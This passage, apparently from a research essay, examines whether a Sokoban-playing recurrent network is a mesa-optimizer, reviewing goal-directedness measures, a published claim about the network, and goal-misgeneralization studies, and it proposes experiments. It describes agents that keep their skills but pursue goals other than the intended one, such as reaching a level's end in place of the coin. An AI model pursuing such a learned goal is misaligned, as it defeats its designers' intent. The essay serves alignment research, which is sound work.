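Competition and commitment still do not establish planning, since a network that adds up evidence from moving dots can show both. They can help test for planning if researchers repeat the search for fixed points after changing what the agent's actions lead to. If closing a distant door removes the attractor for the route behind it, and removing the reward cancels that effect, then the stable states depend on where the routes lead. Combined with probes and interventions, this result would support all four premises with one set of experiments.

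The DRC is a good network to try this on. In some of the examples in which Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route, the decoded arrows did not switch to it. The old route may have remained an attractor, or the network may have stopped revising its route. To distinguish these, researchers could hold the new board constant and push the hidden state toward the shorter route by increasing amounts. If the old route is an attractor, small pushes should fade, and a large enough push should make the network complete the switch by itself. If the network has stopped revising its route, a push should leave only a fragment of the new route.

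## Does the agent pursue a goal?

An agent that plans a route may not have a goal in the sense that matters for mesa-optimizers. "Goal" can mean an end state to which a system returns after a disturbance, an objective that predicts the system's behaviour, or an objective that the system represents internally and uses to choose actions. A ball in a bowl, a thermostat and a planning agent that is given its target illustrate the differences.

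### Returning to an end state

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward some final condition. It focuses especially on negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining distance from the goal to correct what it does next.

A thermostat corrects for disturbances. If someone opens a window and the temperature falls below the set point, the heater runs until the room is warm again. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but it has no sensor to measure its error, so it counts as pursuing a goal only if returning to the same state is enough. The planning agent usually recovers after a disturbance, but it can fail to recover even when its goal stays the same. For example, if someone shoves a Sokoban box into a corner, no later move can get it out.

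Returning after a disturbance is also what defines an attractor, so finding an attractor shows at most this weak kind of goal. Saying that the network minimises some quantity as it settles, as the ball minimises its height, adds nothing to saying that it is stable, because such a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, exists around every asymptotically stable fixed point of a continuous update. For example, the update $h' = 0.5h$ halves the state at each step, so $h^2$, $|h|$ and $h^4$ all shrink, and any of them could pass for the network's objective.

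### Behaviour that an objective predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They compare a system's choices with those of a model agent that pursues a given objective, and measure how much better this model predicts the choices than guessing does. For one decision among $n$ options, the score is

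$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\big]$$

Here $d$ is the system's choice in situation $s$, and $\pi_\beta$ is the model agent. The model agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the option's expected value under the objective. $\beta$ sets how reliably the model agent chooses the better option, and the formula uses the value of $\beta$ that best predicts the system's choices.

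In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 per cent of the time. The model agent that best predicts the mouse also moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its moves are just as predictable.

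A thermostat also scores 0.69 if it always switches the heater correctly and the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. So does a ball that starts on either side of the bowl and always rolls toward the bottom, if we treat its direction as a choice. The formula compares the objective only with chance, but gravity predicts the ball's motion as well as the objective does, so ascribing a goal to the ball doesn't help us predict its motion.

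The measure also can't show how a system makes its choices. All four devices that solve the one-box Sokoban level make the unique best move at each of four steps. Since four moves are available at each step, every device scores $4 \ln 4$, or about 5.5, whether it follows a list or compares routes. Testing more levels would reveal which devices follow a list, but two agents that behave the same way in every situation will always get the same score.

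Other behavioural measures have the same limitation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely a policy is under two sampling methods. The first draws a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it, while the second draws a policy at random. The more likely the policy is under the first method relative to the second, the more goal-directed it is. The paper suggests that a highly goal-directed policy would probably have to select actions internally by their consequences, but the ratio can't confirm this.

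*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates having a goal from being good at reaching it. Its goal-directedness score is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for an agent that makes full use of its capabilities. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still be highly goal-directed. Similarly, a Sokoban agent that fails hard levels may be trying to solve them as well as it can.

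### An objective used to choose

In the strictest sense, a system pursues a goal only if something inside it represents the objective and determines which option the system takes. The ball has no such representation. The thermostat comes closer, since it stores a set point, and turning the dial changes what it does. But it compares the set point only with the present temperature, not with the predicted results of different actions. The planning agent predicts where each route leads and compares the result with the target it was given.

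Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective. Ensuring that the learned objective is desirable is called inner alignment.

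### The claim about the Sokoban network

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues claimed that their DRC settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" excludes cases such as the earlier proposal that transformers, the networks behind language models, optimise a regression error while processing their input. Taufeeque and colleagues consider that "hardly agentic behavior". Their own argument has three premises:

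1. The DRC plans internally.
2. It has learned a value function, in the form of path activity, which selects among plans.
3. This value function differs from the training reward because it ignores the 0.1-point penalty for each step.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the difference as benign. In their slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, they again present the network as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". There seems to be no detailed published reply, but their own results can be used to test the argument.

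The premise about planning is the strongest, because the competition between pieces of route meets a loose version of Hubinger's search requirement, at least for a single box. It is less clear that the network has an objective for evaluating the routes.

### Is path activity a value?

Strong activity in a path channel could mean that a move is good, or only that it is possible and likely to happen. Two findings support the first reading. Activity determines which route survives, and negative activity spreads back from obstacles much as a bad result spreads back through a game-playing program's search. But activity that only marked possible moves could also determine which route survives, and a wall makes a route impossible rather than less rewarding. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the process to spreading information back from "invalid or low-reward paths", but their worked example of backtracking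 involves only an invalid path.

Their appendix also distinguishes a search algorithm's heuristic, which determines which possibilities to explore next, from its value function, which determines which plan to choose at the end. Path activity seems to combine the two. In the DRC, strong activity both extends a route and suppresses competing ones. Some of what looks like a value may therefore be a heuristic, which guides the search without specifying its goal.

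The DRC's forecast of future reward probably reflects the length of the plan, because Taufeeque and colleagues think the network computes the forecast by counting active path squares. But the agent doesn't use this forecast to choose a move. Neither the forecast nor the path activity has been shown to perform both functions of a value function, which are to estimate reward and to use the estimate to select a plan.

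To test whether path activity represents value, researchers could change what a target is worth without changing the layout. Standard Sokoban doesn't allow this because every target earns the same reward. Researchers could instead train a DRC on levels with one box and two targets, with each target's reward shown in the image. Suppose one target is worth 1 point and the other 3, and the experimenter raises the 3 to 5. The better route stays the same, so a marker of the agent's future moves should not change. If path activity represents value, it should increase along the route to the better target, at least before competition drives it to the maximum.

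### Is the target the agent's own goal?

Every image the DRC receives includes the targets. Its kernels start pieces of route at target squares, so the goal's location comes from the input, as it does for the planning agent that is given its target. A maze solver shows why this matters. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network trained on 9×9 mazes that appears to solve a 33×33 maze by eliminating dead ends. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because the network can connect any two marked points, but describes its range of goals as too limited to be of much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

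Receiving a target as input doesn't rule out having a goal. A courier reads each address from the parcel but has a lasting goal of delivering parcels. The DRC might likewise have a lasting goal of getting boxes onto whatever squares look like targets. That goal would be in the weights, specifically the kernels that start routes at targets, and not in the location of any particular target.

Whether those kernels explicitly represent an objective is debatable. They make the network behave as if boxes belong on targets, but a thermostat's wiring also makes it behave as if rooms should be warm. An experimenter could get better evidence by editing the channels that mark targets so that they mark an empty square as one. If routes then grew toward that square and the agent delivered a box there, the network would be using an internal representation of targets to plan where boxes go. A thermostat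 has no such representation, though this result would not show that the network has a general measure of how good each outcome is.

### A preference for short paths without counting steps

The claim that the DRC's value function ignores path length is based on the test in which the network chose a partly built route of 13 squares over one of 7. The six extra pushes reduce the reward by at least 0.6 points.

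However, the researchers had given both routes a head start. Without one, the shorter route usually wins because it connects first. The preference for short paths therefore comes from timing, even though no number in the path channels represents length.

Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, does something similar. It explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit. This always finds a shortest path in a maze without comparing the lengths of complete paths, yet a programmer would still say the algorithm is designed to find short paths. By the same reasoning, the DRC's timing can count as part of its objective if the aim is to predict what it does on ordinary levels. The timing can't count as an explicitly represented objective, because the network contains no step penalty that a researcher could read or change.

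This weakens the premise that the DRC's objective differs from the training reward. Even if path activity leaves out the step penalty, other parts of the network may compensate for the omission. The remaining errors may also come from a rough way of evaluating plans rather than a different goal, just as a chess beginner who judges positions by counting pieces is still trying to win.

Levels where the easiest route to build is not the one that earns the most reward would give better evidence. The DRC extends routes more strongly in a straight line than around corners, so it might prefer a long route with few corners. Each corner adds at least two moves, because the agent has to walk round to another side of the box. Once the agent is behind the box, a route with 8 pushes and three corners takes at least 14 moves, while one with 14 pushes and one corner takes at least 16. If both routes can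 be completed in these minimums, the first earns 0.2 points more before discounting. An agent that reliably chose the second would be giving up reward to follow the route its kernels build more easily.

### Separating the learned goal from the trained one

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example from a video game. The agent received a reward only for collecting a coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin usually was during training. The reward function was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

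*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many levels must require different behaviour for the two goals before an agent learns the right one. In one environment, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then misses at most 0.01 of reward per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward could therefore produce this mouse.

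In their experiments, ordinary training produced mice with the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the corner. The researchers also tried methods that search for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the highest reward it could get. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret where the cheese is far from the corner, so these methods train it more on those levels. All of them produced the right behaviour when only 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner.

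In another of their environments, the mouse can learn to value a means to its reward as a goal in itself. It needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. In test levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting ones it doesn't need. One of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training here because it estimated regret badly.

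Agents can have consistent preferences even between objects that training never asked them to compare. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects and recorded which it reached first. To test for consistency, they gave each object a score and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

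$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the scores. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, for example, A should beat C about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the others.

The agents generally followed shape more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history using a model with ten changing variables, although each agent had 4.8 million weights. This is good evidence for goals in the predictive sense, but it does not show that the agents represent the scores internally, because the researchers inferred the scores entirely from behaviour.

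Neither study tested recurrent agents. Brown and Young used convolutional networks, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the memory layer in a standard design with a layer that has no memory. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a comparable test on a recurrent agent.

The existing Sokoban network would allow a simple test of which goal the agent pursues. It trained only on levels with four boxes and four targets, where "put every box on a target" and "fill every target" have the same solution. With three boxes and four targets, the two goals differ once the agent has placed all three boxes. An agent that wants every box on a target should then leave the boxes alone, whereas one that wants every target filled may keep moving a box to the empty target. Levels with three boxes and three targets would show whether the agent can handle fewer than four boxes.

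A more informative experiment would train new DRCs with a coloured mark on every target, then test them with the marks and targets on different squares. If an agent took boxes to the marks, even around unfamiliar obstacles, it would have learned the wrong goal but kept its ability to plan. This could be visible in the path channels before the first move, because route segments would extend backward from the marks instead of the targets. If the internal signal for the marks sets the destination, suppressing it should stop those routes from forming.

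Researchers could repeat the training with marks and targets on different squares in 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of levels, and examine copies of each network saved during training. They could then see whether routes start growing from the targets before the agent's choices change, and whether an agent that behaves correctly still builds some routes toward the marks.
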